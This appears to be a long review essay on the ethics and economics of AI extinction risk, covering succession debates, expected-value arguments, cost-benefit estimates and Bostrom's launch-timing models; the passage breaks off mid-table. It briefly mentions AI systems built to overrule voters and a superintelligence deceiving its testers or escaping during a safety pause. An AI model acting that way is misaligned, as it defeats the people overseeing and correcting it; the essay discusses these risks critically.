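Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), he argued that utilitarians who work at AI companies endanger humanity.

As evidence, Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of people in the industry would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than we are, and about 5% because they expect it to be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also traces ties between Anthropic and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many utilitarian members. Holden Karnofsky, for example, co-founded two of the movement's central organizations, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Hendrycks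 adds that Bostrom's former institute in Oxford sometimes used "x-risk" for threats to intelligent life and "hx-risk" for threats to humans in particular.

He also quotes people who welcome succession. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, said human extinction "would be OK" if we were really holding the universe back.

This evidence shows that successionists exist and that people with utilitarian sympathies hold senior posts, but not that the people in those posts are successionists. Critch's figures are one man's estimates, and a marriage is poor evidence of someone's views on population ethics. The bluntest quotations come from Sutton, Guillaume Verdon and the former Google chief executive Larry Page, all of whom Hendrycks classes as accelerationists. Accelerationists want to maximize intelligence, complexity and energy use, and Hendrycks considers them less dangerous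 than utilitarians. To show that utilitarians are interested in handing control to AI, he quotes people who have worked at Forethought, a think tank.

David Krueger, another AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and see this as the next step in evolution, according to openparliament.ca. Their view sounds more like accelerationism than concern for well-being.

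Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. He infers the danger from what utilitarianism might recommend if human survival and total well-being came into conflict. Suppose the public voted to keep humans in charge of everything, and some employees believed this would prevent vast numbers of happy digital lives. They might release AI systems that could overrule the voters, and accept some risk that humanity would die out. Hendrycks gives no example of anyone doing this, but the possibility leads him to call utilitarian influence a "severe insider threat" and to suggest that the American government block it once AI can do more of the research itself.

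Effective altruists discussed the essay in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a thread on the movement's online forum. One commenter objected that the movement is almost obsessively worried about human extinction. A utilitarian may want humans to stay in control, the commenter added, because AI systems might have no well-being or might suffer. Another argued that an AI with the wrong goals would pursue those goals rather than anyone's happiness, so someone who wants flourishing successors still has to solve alignment first. The thread also includes a complaint that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its implications, and that slave owners would have disliked them too.

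Public statements by some staff also count against the charge. Axios reported that Coxon, in a warning that Hubinger backed, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger's support would be odd if he thought the loss of those lives acceptable, but we can't tell from his support what he would think of a successor that was certain to flourish. Hendrycks is right that a utilitarian's support for human survival depends on facts about AI well-being, so the public has good reason to ask developers whose survival they mean to protect.

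The problem also arises outside utilitarianism and AI companies. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, criticize three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI. They think the general principles in all three could lead people to rank human interests far below those of animals or AI systems, although the books themselves suggest fairly conservative policies.

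### Could some AI systems be "us"?

Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks whether an AI system could be one of us, in which case humanity might survive as AI. The answer depends on what we are. Animalists hold that each of us is a biological organism. If so, no silicon system could be one of us, even if it thought and felt as we do. The psychological approach holds that we are minds that persist over time through connections such as memories, plans and character. Many people believe that if a surgeon moved your brain to another body, you would go with it, and this belief favours the psychological approach.

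Even then, an AI system could count as one of us only if it had the right kind of mental life. No AI system could qualify if consciousness requires living tissue, but if consciousness depends only on how a system functions, some might count as our "exceptionally gifted brethren", and we might not be extinct even if only they remained. Sauchelli doubts that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness, so he doubts that any of them are one of us.

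Both theories have awkward results. Suppose that people could survive an environmental disaster only by gradually replacing most of their bodies with synthetic parts. An animalist would have to call that extinction, but Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would not. On some versions of the psychological approach, an event that wiped everyone's memories would be an existential threat even if it physically harmed nobody.

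Even if a successor counted as one of "us", that would not excuse how it came to power. If conscious AI systems killed eight billion people, the harm to the victims would be the same whether or not the killers were among "us", and Sauchelli allows that this could be a catastrophe even if they were.

### Reasons to favour humanity

People might also be entitled to favour human beings over equally deserving outsiders. Shulman and Bostrom note that governments spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, and that a species might likewise put its own members first. They urge caution, because people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals. If we favour someone because they belong to our community, the same reason may also justify favouring an AI assistant we work with every day over a human stranger far away.

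*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes a theory in which an agent multiplies each being's well-being, *w*, by its connectedness to the agent, *c*, and adds up the results: *S* = Σ *c* · *w*. Connectedness runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the being carries of the agent's pattern, such as memories, values and relationships. The formula gives egoism if *c* is 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else, and utilitarianism if *c* is 1 for everyone.

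Hendrycks thinks the right answer lies between counting only human survival and counting the survival of any intelligent successor. He divides the credit for any shared feature among all who have it, so a hundred trillion interchangeable AI systems could not outweigh a human community by numbers alone.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog attacks this theory in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. Sharing a favourite colour with a stranger gives nobody more reason to help them, and a parent should help a child for the child's sake, not because the child carries part of the parent's pattern. Because the theory divides credit among copies, it might also permit killing everyone on Earth if an exact copy of Earth existed elsewhere, since little that was unique would be lost, even though the theory is meant to protect us from replacement. The rough figures in Hendrycks's appendix, which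 he calls illustrative, imply that a person should give himself about 360 billion times the weight of a foreign stranger.

These objections seriously damage Eigenism, but they don't refute every kind of partiality. A mother can favour her adopted son because she is his mother, however little he resembles her. People might care about humanity in the same way, because they belong to it and inherited what earlier people made. Finneron-Burns also includes human bodies in her definition of humanity, since it may matter to us that they carry on. Sauchelli is not persuaded, and asks why bodily kinship should matter enough to guide policy. Whatever the answer, loyalty to humanity would not entitle anyone to mistreat conscious machines, just as a mother's love does not entitle her to mistreat other children.

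### What a duty to protect human survival must assume

A developer can have a duty not to kill humans without favouring them over machines. On a rights-based view, living people have a claim not to be killed, and the happiness of whoever might replace them does not cancel it. This rules out a violent takeover even if the AI systems would flourish afterwards. A simple utilitarian cannot rely on such a claim, and to oppose such a takeover has to argue that the replacement would go badly.

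A duty to prevent a peaceful succession requires further assumptions. Suppose that over several centuries people freely have fewer children, while conscious AI systems gradually take over their work, their institutions and finally their cities. Nobody kills anyone or breaks a promise. Developers who think they must prevent this have to assume either that the successors would lack something that matters, or that humanity has a value or a claim on our loyalty that does not pass to them. Better evidence about machine consciousness could overturn the first assumption but not the second. Anyone who relies on the second has to explain why it isn't mere prejudice in favour of our own kind.

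A company that promises only to reduce existential risk has therefore not clearly promised to keep human beings in existence, and it should state that promise explicitly if it intends to make it.

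## From the size of the stakes to a duty

A company that wants to prevent human extinction still has to decide how much it should give up for that aim. People who think the answer is "almost anything" usually rely on expected value. They multiply the probability that an act, such as releasing a model, causes the catastrophe by the number of lives that would be lost, and compare the product with what the company would have to give up to avoid the risk.

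The expected number of deaths is the average over a very large number of releases with the same risk, not a forecast for any one of them. If a release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, then almost certainly nobody dies.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applied this method to GPT-5 before OpenAI released it. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, that would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he called "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

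He then changes the number of lives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. One millionth of 10¹⁶ is ten billion, so the same release now has an expected death toll larger than the world's present population.

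Both calculations use the same AI system and probability, but one answer is over a million times larger because it includes people who would never be born. "Death toll" is a misleading name for this figure, since nobody would kill them. The larger figure depends on the premise that preventing a good life is as great a loss as ending one. Bostrom openly states this premise as a simplifying assumption that the value of a life does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. He also assumes that lives usually have positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. Someone who thinks that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse will count the future lives as zero and get 8,000 again.

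### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had already used the size of the future to ask how fast technology should advance. The paper begins with the unused energy of stars. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each of them, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling them.

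Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk should take priority over building as fast as possible, because a delay loses far less than extinction would. Longtermists give the same reason for delaying advanced AI. Galaxies last for billions of years, and he calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, since 1% of a billion years is ten million.

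The same reasoning implies a very demanding rule for developers. If the future would last a billion years, a one-year delay is worthwhile whenever it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion, so almost any serious safety test would justify the wait. Bostrom addresses this conclusion to utilitarians who count possible people. He thinks a utilitarian with a person-affecting view would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before the benefits arrive.

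In the 2013 paper he turned the priority of safety into a rule called "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", one that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind and grants that there are other moral ends.

In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reject maxipok even as a rule for longtermists. They think it assumes that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If many futures lie in between, people can also do a great deal of good or harm by influencing which values and institutions last, and who holds power. For example, a developer that keeps its systems in very few hands might make extinction less likely but also make the future much worse, though not catastrophic.

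These calculations rank outcomes, and deriving a duty from a ranking requires a further premise. Most people agree that giving half one's income to good charities would be better than keeping it, but they don't think everyone must. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend longtermism, supply a premise that *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* quotes and supports. They hold that a person ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and no serious moral constraint forbids it.

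A developer that could lower the risk of extinction by waiting a few months seems to meet these conditions, because it would lose mostly money and market position. But the principle applies to anyone who could help. A bank that could lower the same risk by giving up as little would have the same duty, even if it had never built an AI system. The principle therefore leaves out the important fact that developers would be creating the danger.

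### Very small chances of very large losses

Multiplying probabilities by lives can give absurd results when the probability is tiny and the number of lives is huge. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) presents it as a conversation between an unarmed mugger and Blaise Pascal, who always maximizes expected happiness. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises Pascal an extra 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that this is true. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, while the wallet's contents are worth one, so he hands over the wallet.

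In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour rewrites the story with human extinction in place of magic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a plague will soon kill everyone. The stranger says a brewery that also develops vaccines could prevent it, but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy the stranger a pint. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance, and gives the pint a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, buying the pint still saves ten lives in expectation.

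The stranger then points out that the same reasoning applies to everything else Pascal does. On the way to the shops he might run over a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. If he maximizes expected value, he must always choose the route that seems least likely to end humanity, and hardly anything else about his life will matter.

The reply that we should ignore very small probabilities is hard to apply consistently, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by 0.1% of its current value. Every exchange looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has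 less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory about the value of uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features:

- It can be reckless, and recommend giving up a sure thing, however good, for a minute chance of something vast.
- It can be timid, and permit someone to refuse an arbitrarily large gain in order to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
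- It can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how much value additional good lives can add. A limit would prevent this, but Beckstead and Thomas doubt that all kinds of value have one. Another year of suffering, for instance, doesn't seem to matter less because many such years came before it.

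The mugger gives us reason to distrust a conclusion that depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical number, though he doesn't refute the expected-value argument, because every alternative has its own strange results. Häggström notes that some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which include space settlement and digital minds, would give trillions of expected deaths even at a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Acting on such figures would rule out even crossing a street. Häggström takes the 8,000 expected deaths very seriously, but he isn't willing to call a one-in-a-million risk forbidden on that calculation alone.

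Defenders also reply that the risks they care about are not tiny. Greaves and MacAskill think the probabilities may be large enough to avoid the problem, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their work. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting, where one person's chance of changing the result is small but nobody considers it a case of Pascal's mugging.

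This reply applies well to developers. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more is in a very different position from Pascal's, although the share of that risk due to a single release may be much smaller. A company would also find it hard to show that its risk was minute. Bostrom points out that when an analysis finds a very low probability, most of the danger may lie in the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose engineers calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they have made a serious mistake and the risk is actually 1%. That possibility alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times their figure.

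### Thorstad's corrections to the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully. But in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he disputes how many a reduction in risk would save.

One mistake concerns the period that the risk covers. Bostrom wrote that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, because one hundred-millionth of 10¹⁶ is 10⁸. The calculation works only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the next billion years. Humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, so this seemingly tiny reduction would require people to become about a hundred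 thousand times safer and stay that way for ten million centuries. People alive now can affect the risk in this century, and perhaps in the next few, but probably not in the millionth century.

Longtermists also tend to forget that averting one danger leaves others. Suppose that every century carries a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity has an 80% chance of getting through one century, 64% of getting through two and 51% of getting through three. Continued indefinitely, these chances add up to four, so humanity can expect about four more centuries instead of Bostrom's ten million. With a billion people in each century, that is four billion more lives. If the risk is 1% per century, the expected number of lives is about 100 billion.

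The last mistake is to assume that the population will stay near the largest number the Earth could support. Most demographers expect it to peak by about 2100 and then fall. Thorstad cites Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if there is never a catastrophe. He admits such long projections are uncertain. He also leaves digital minds out of this part of his argument, and a future population that included them could be much larger.

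The corrections change Häggström's example a great deal. Each row below uses the same one-in-a-million risk.

| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Future people, on Bostrom's estimate | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion |
| The same, with a 1% extinction risk every century | About 100 billion | 100,000 |
| The same, with a 20% extinction risk every century | 4 billion | 4,000 |
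| Future people if fertility stays low, with no other extinction risk | 20–30 billion | 20,000–30,000 |

At the 20% level, the future people count for less than the living ones, and Bostrom's preference for safety over speed weakens. If humanity can expect only four more centuries, a one-year delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about one in 400, rather than one in a billion, to be worthwhile.

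Thorstad shows that such corrections can affect practical advice. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie studied a hypothetical $250 billion programme that would lower the risk from biological threats by 1%. In one of their models, it cost $18–50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumed a total risk of 20% per century and that the programme would lower risk only in this century, the cost rose to $35,000–100,000. Some governments would still pay that, but he estimates that the best health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

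Surprisingly, pessimism about humanity's prospects weakens the longtermist argument, because people gain less by averting one danger when many others lie ahead. Longtermists can respond that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. If it fell to one in a million per century, the expected number of future lives would be about 10¹⁵, and most of Bostrom's case would hold again. Anyone who uses the astronomical figures therefore has to explain why people will become so much safer and what will keep them safe for a million centuries, although Thorstad has not shown that the future will be small.

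### What living people would have to give up

Even if the arithmetic is right, the duty it implies may be too demanding. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley say that the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots". If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice by living people would be justified to reduce the risk of extinction slightly.

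Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government might do on this basis. It could pay scientists large salaries to abandon any technology that carried even a very small existential risk. It could build underground colonies whose inhabitants never left, so that they could restore civilization after a disaster. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Strict limits on new technology might also deprive people of cures for their diseases. Shulman and Thornley think no democratic government could keep up such a policy, because it would lose the support of most of its citizens.

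Toby Ord disagrees. He says many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without counting trillions of future people. For example, someone may feel that it would be terrible for our generation to break a chain of some 10,000. He adds that believing people matter equally whenever they live does not commit anyone to vast sacrifices, just as believing they matter equally wherever they live does not. A longtermist can accept limits on what morality may ask of a person, and stricter limits on what a government may force people to endure for others' benefit.

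Ord's proposals are modest. He says the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its output on reducing existential risks. He would increase this at least a hundredfold, to more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps to 1% of output in the long run.

In reply, one of the chapter's two authors agreed that some longtermist arguments do not overshoot, but objected that they give governments no way to decide which projects to fund. An official needs to know how much a project must reduce the risk for each billion dollars it costs, and respect for a chain of generations does not provide that figure.

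Ord is right that a longtermist need not support extreme sacrifices. But once there is a limit on how much people must sacrifice, that limit determines what they owe, and it matters little whether the future holds 10¹⁵ lives or 10⁵⁰.

### Counting only the people alive now

Shulman and Thornley's alternative is the kind of cost-benefit analysis that governments already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk of catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in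 such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a set of precautions for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion towards AI safety and governance. They estimate the benefits as follows:

- The precautions lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
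- Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- American officials value a "statistical life" at $7 million or more, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million each, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

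The benefit exceeds the cost even though the calculation gives no value to people in other countries or to the existence of future generations. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

The weakest number is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. They think the real figure is probably nearer 0.5, and the precautions would break even at about 0.06. The 17% is also less reliable than it looks, because it includes Ord's 10% for AI. Shulman and Thornley treat that 10% as the chance of at least five billion deaths, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive. Leaving out AI would lower the total to about 8%. This would not overturn their conclusion, since most of the spending is on pandemics.

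The economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP every year on AI risk would be worthwhile even if we gave no weight to the welfare of future generations.

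Shulman and Thornley still think the government should spend whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year, enough to build large refuges where some people could survive a catastrophe. They say longtermists may try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay more, but should not press governments to go beyond what citizens are willing to support.

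### From governments to companies

Governments are the natural audience for these calculations. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion but notes that he doesn't say who should pay. She suggests that each national government might pay on behalf of its own citizens.

A developer can't simply copy a government's calculation, because an American agency may have reason to count mainly American lives, but a company whose product could kill people everywhere does not. Worldwide, a 0.1-percentage-point change in the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people amounts to five million expected deaths. The company's own accounts are an even worse guide, because they include the cost of a delay but not the danger to everyone else. At $7 million per life, removing Häggström's one-in-a-million risk would be worth $56 billion to people now alive, but a company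 that considered only its profits would have little reason to spend anything close to that.

The democratic limit also applies differently to companies. Shulman and Thornley want to stop governments from imposing heavy burdens on citizens for the sake of people who may never exist. A company that holds back a product taxes nobody, although people may lose any benefit they would have had from it. Because the limit protects citizens, it would be odd for a company to cite it as a reason to expose them to more danger.

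Creating a danger is also morally different from failing to reduce one. A government that decides against a safer road leaves an existing danger in place, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous system puts people at risk by its own act. Paying the value of a statistical life for each expected death would not make that permissible. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore show that a company has spent too little on safety, but not that it has met all its obligations to the people it endangers.

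Developers already have a duty not to endanger others recklessly, and the size of the stakes makes that duty much more demanding, even counting only people now alive. A 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which calls for extraordinary care. Häggström thinks longtermism has much in its favour, but he has come to regard it as an "impractical detour" in arguments about AI, because the danger to living people is reason enough to act.

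Future lives provide a reason of a new kind if their absence is a loss, but this reason changes the verdict in fewer cases than the huge numbers suggest. It could change the verdict when the risk is very small. At one in a billion, the expected number of deaths among living people is eight, which the benefits of a useful product might easily outweigh, while Bostrom's estimate adds an expected loss of ten million future lives. However, the arithmetic is least trustworthy when the risk is this small. The other case is where advanced AI would do living people so much good that they had reason to accept a serious risk of extinction, since future people would lose everything if extinction occurred.

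## Whether benefits to living people could justify the gamble

A company that holds back a powerful AI system might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also withhold cures from people who then die. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks whether the chance to save such people could justify a serious risk of killing everyone. He thinks superintelligence could cure every disease and restore old people to youthful health. If so, people now alive have to weigh the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe against the near-certainty of dying within decades without superintelligence.

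Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make, than like risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient will probably die within months. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. Whether he should have it, and when, depends on how much risk he can bear, how good his life would be afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

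Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view throughout the paper, so the lives of future generations count for nothing. This is why the paper differs so much from his earlier work, in which the size of the future made even very long delays worthwhile. In reply to readers, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible mixed view, and that working out what each part implies is useful.

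### How a 97% risk could lengthen the average life

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that without it, people would have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. He assumes that with it, everyone's annual risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Someone who faced that risk every year would live about 1,400 more years on average.

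Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. The launch then gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, and it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The general version also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. A constant yearly risk *m* gives a life expectancy of 1/*m*, so a person can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ without the launch and (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ with it. The launch is the better choice if

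*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁)/(*q*₁ · *m*₀).

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and no change in quality, this gives 97% again. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. Even if superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%, and it would be 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

Bostrom wrote that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis would be highly misleading. Under his assumptions, 97% is only the risk above which a launch shortens the average life. The figure also leaves out the option of waiting until a launch is safer, which most people who worry about AI prefer.

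### How long to wait

In the next version of the model, safety research gradually lowers the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. With 40 years of life expectancy and a constant death rate, 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. The best time to launch is when another year of research would no longer reduce the risk enough to outweigh that year's deaths.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls each year by a tenth of its current value. After 9.4 years it is down to 19%. One more year would lower it by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each of them would have had an 81% chance of surviving a launch, so the year would also cost about two points. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

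*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which it falls (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

He then adds three assumptions. The first is a discount rate of 3%, so people value a year of life less the further off it is. The second is that life after the launch is twice as good as life now. The third is that extra years have diminishing returns. Ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise have 30 than to someone who would otherwise have 1,390, and few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The delays in the table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and each column keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left.

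| Risk today and how fast it falls | Length of life only | Adding a 3% discount rate | Adding better life after launch | Adding diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
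| 50%, falling 50% a year | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 95%, not falling | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch | Never launch |

Discounting lengthens the wait in most of these cases, because centuries of extra life in the distant future count for less. A better life after the launch shortens the wait, and diminishing returns lengthen it again. Delays also tend to be short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because people gain little by waiting. That is why, in the first column, it is best to launch immediately when the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year.

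Even after the longer delays, the risk remains high. With all the assumptions included, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year is still 20.6% at the best launch date.

The most extreme results depend on two assumptions. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is appalled that some of Bostrom's cases favour an immediate launch at a 95% risk. That result requires both that waiting would not make the launch any safer and that people care as much about the year 3000 as about next year. If safety doesn't improve but the discount rate is 3%, the highest worthwhile risk under Bostrom's formulas drops from 97% to 44%.

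The model's death rate is a more serious problem. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population, but the model uses an annual rate of 2.5%. Forty years may be a fair estimate of how long people have left on average, but most of the deaths will come late in that period, when today's young people are old. A constant rate makes many of those deaths happen earlier, so the loss of life from a short delay looks about three times as large as it is. If only lifespan counts and the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting would remain worthwhile at today's death rate until the risk was about 6%, compared with Bostrom's figure of 19%. The true figure would be somewhat above 6%, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

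### Priority to the old, the sick and the poor

A healthy 20-year-old can probably wait 15 years for a launch, but an 85-year-old would probably die first. People whose lives are miserable also have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from a success. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch. If a society gives extra weight to its worst-off members, as many moral theories do, the best launch date for the society as a whole is also earlier.

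One reply is that dying at 30 is much more tragic than dying at 90 after a full life. On this view, young people have the stronger claim, and a later, safer launch is better for them. Bostrom rejects this idea, which he compares to a cup that can hold only so much life. He suspects that extra years look unattractive in old age because they now bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for perfect health during the rest of it. Over two in three would part with no more than a month.

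He may be right about the value of a healthy 91st year. However, giving priority to the worst off does not settle who should bear the risk. A launch meant to save the dying would also endanger every child, and a child who died as a result would have had one of the shortest lives.

### Fast development followed by a short pause

Safety research may progress unevenly. Before anyone has built a superintelligence, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once one exists, they can study it directly under controlled conditions and perhaps use it in their research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

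On these assumptions, it is often best to reach the capability quickly and then wait a few months or years before using it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose superintelligence is five years away, launching it now would carry a 50% risk of extinction, and that risk falls by 5% a year until the system exists. If the five-year wait is fixed, the best pause before launch is 1.3 years. If developers could skip the wait, it would be best to do so and still pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would then be about 26% instead of 20%, so people would accept six more percentage points of extinction risk to get the benefits five years sooner.

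Using safety tests to decide when to launch can work better than setting the date in advance. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% risk would pass four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very risky system but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the version of the model where superintelligence is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to postpone a launch when the results are bad.

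The argument for speed relies heavily on the burst of progress, whose size Bostrom assumes. If a superintelligence could deceive its testers or escape during the pause, the most productive months for safety research would also be very dangerous. A single company may also be unable to pause for long enough. Bostrom notes that it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is a matter of months, so a company that stopped for 1.3 years would probably lose it. He thinks governments could impose longer pauses, but he lists many ways these could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or turning into a permanent ban. A developer who cites him in favour of moving fast therefore needs a believable plan for stopping at the end.

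### Jones on wealth and longer lives

Economists had already compared the benefits of AI with the risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, with a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. He says the 1% is made up.

In his model, people should keep running this AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. An American's year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption. That ratio rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for additional money.

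How soon it reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, which economists call log utility, people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra money falls faster, at a rate many economists consider more realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never switch the AI on, because the growth rate divided by the risk is only 5, which is less than 6.

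Jones also considers a risk that people take only once, at the start. In the table, a higher "risk aversion" means that extra money loses value faster as people get richer, and the percentages are the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

| What AI provides if it succeeds | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|
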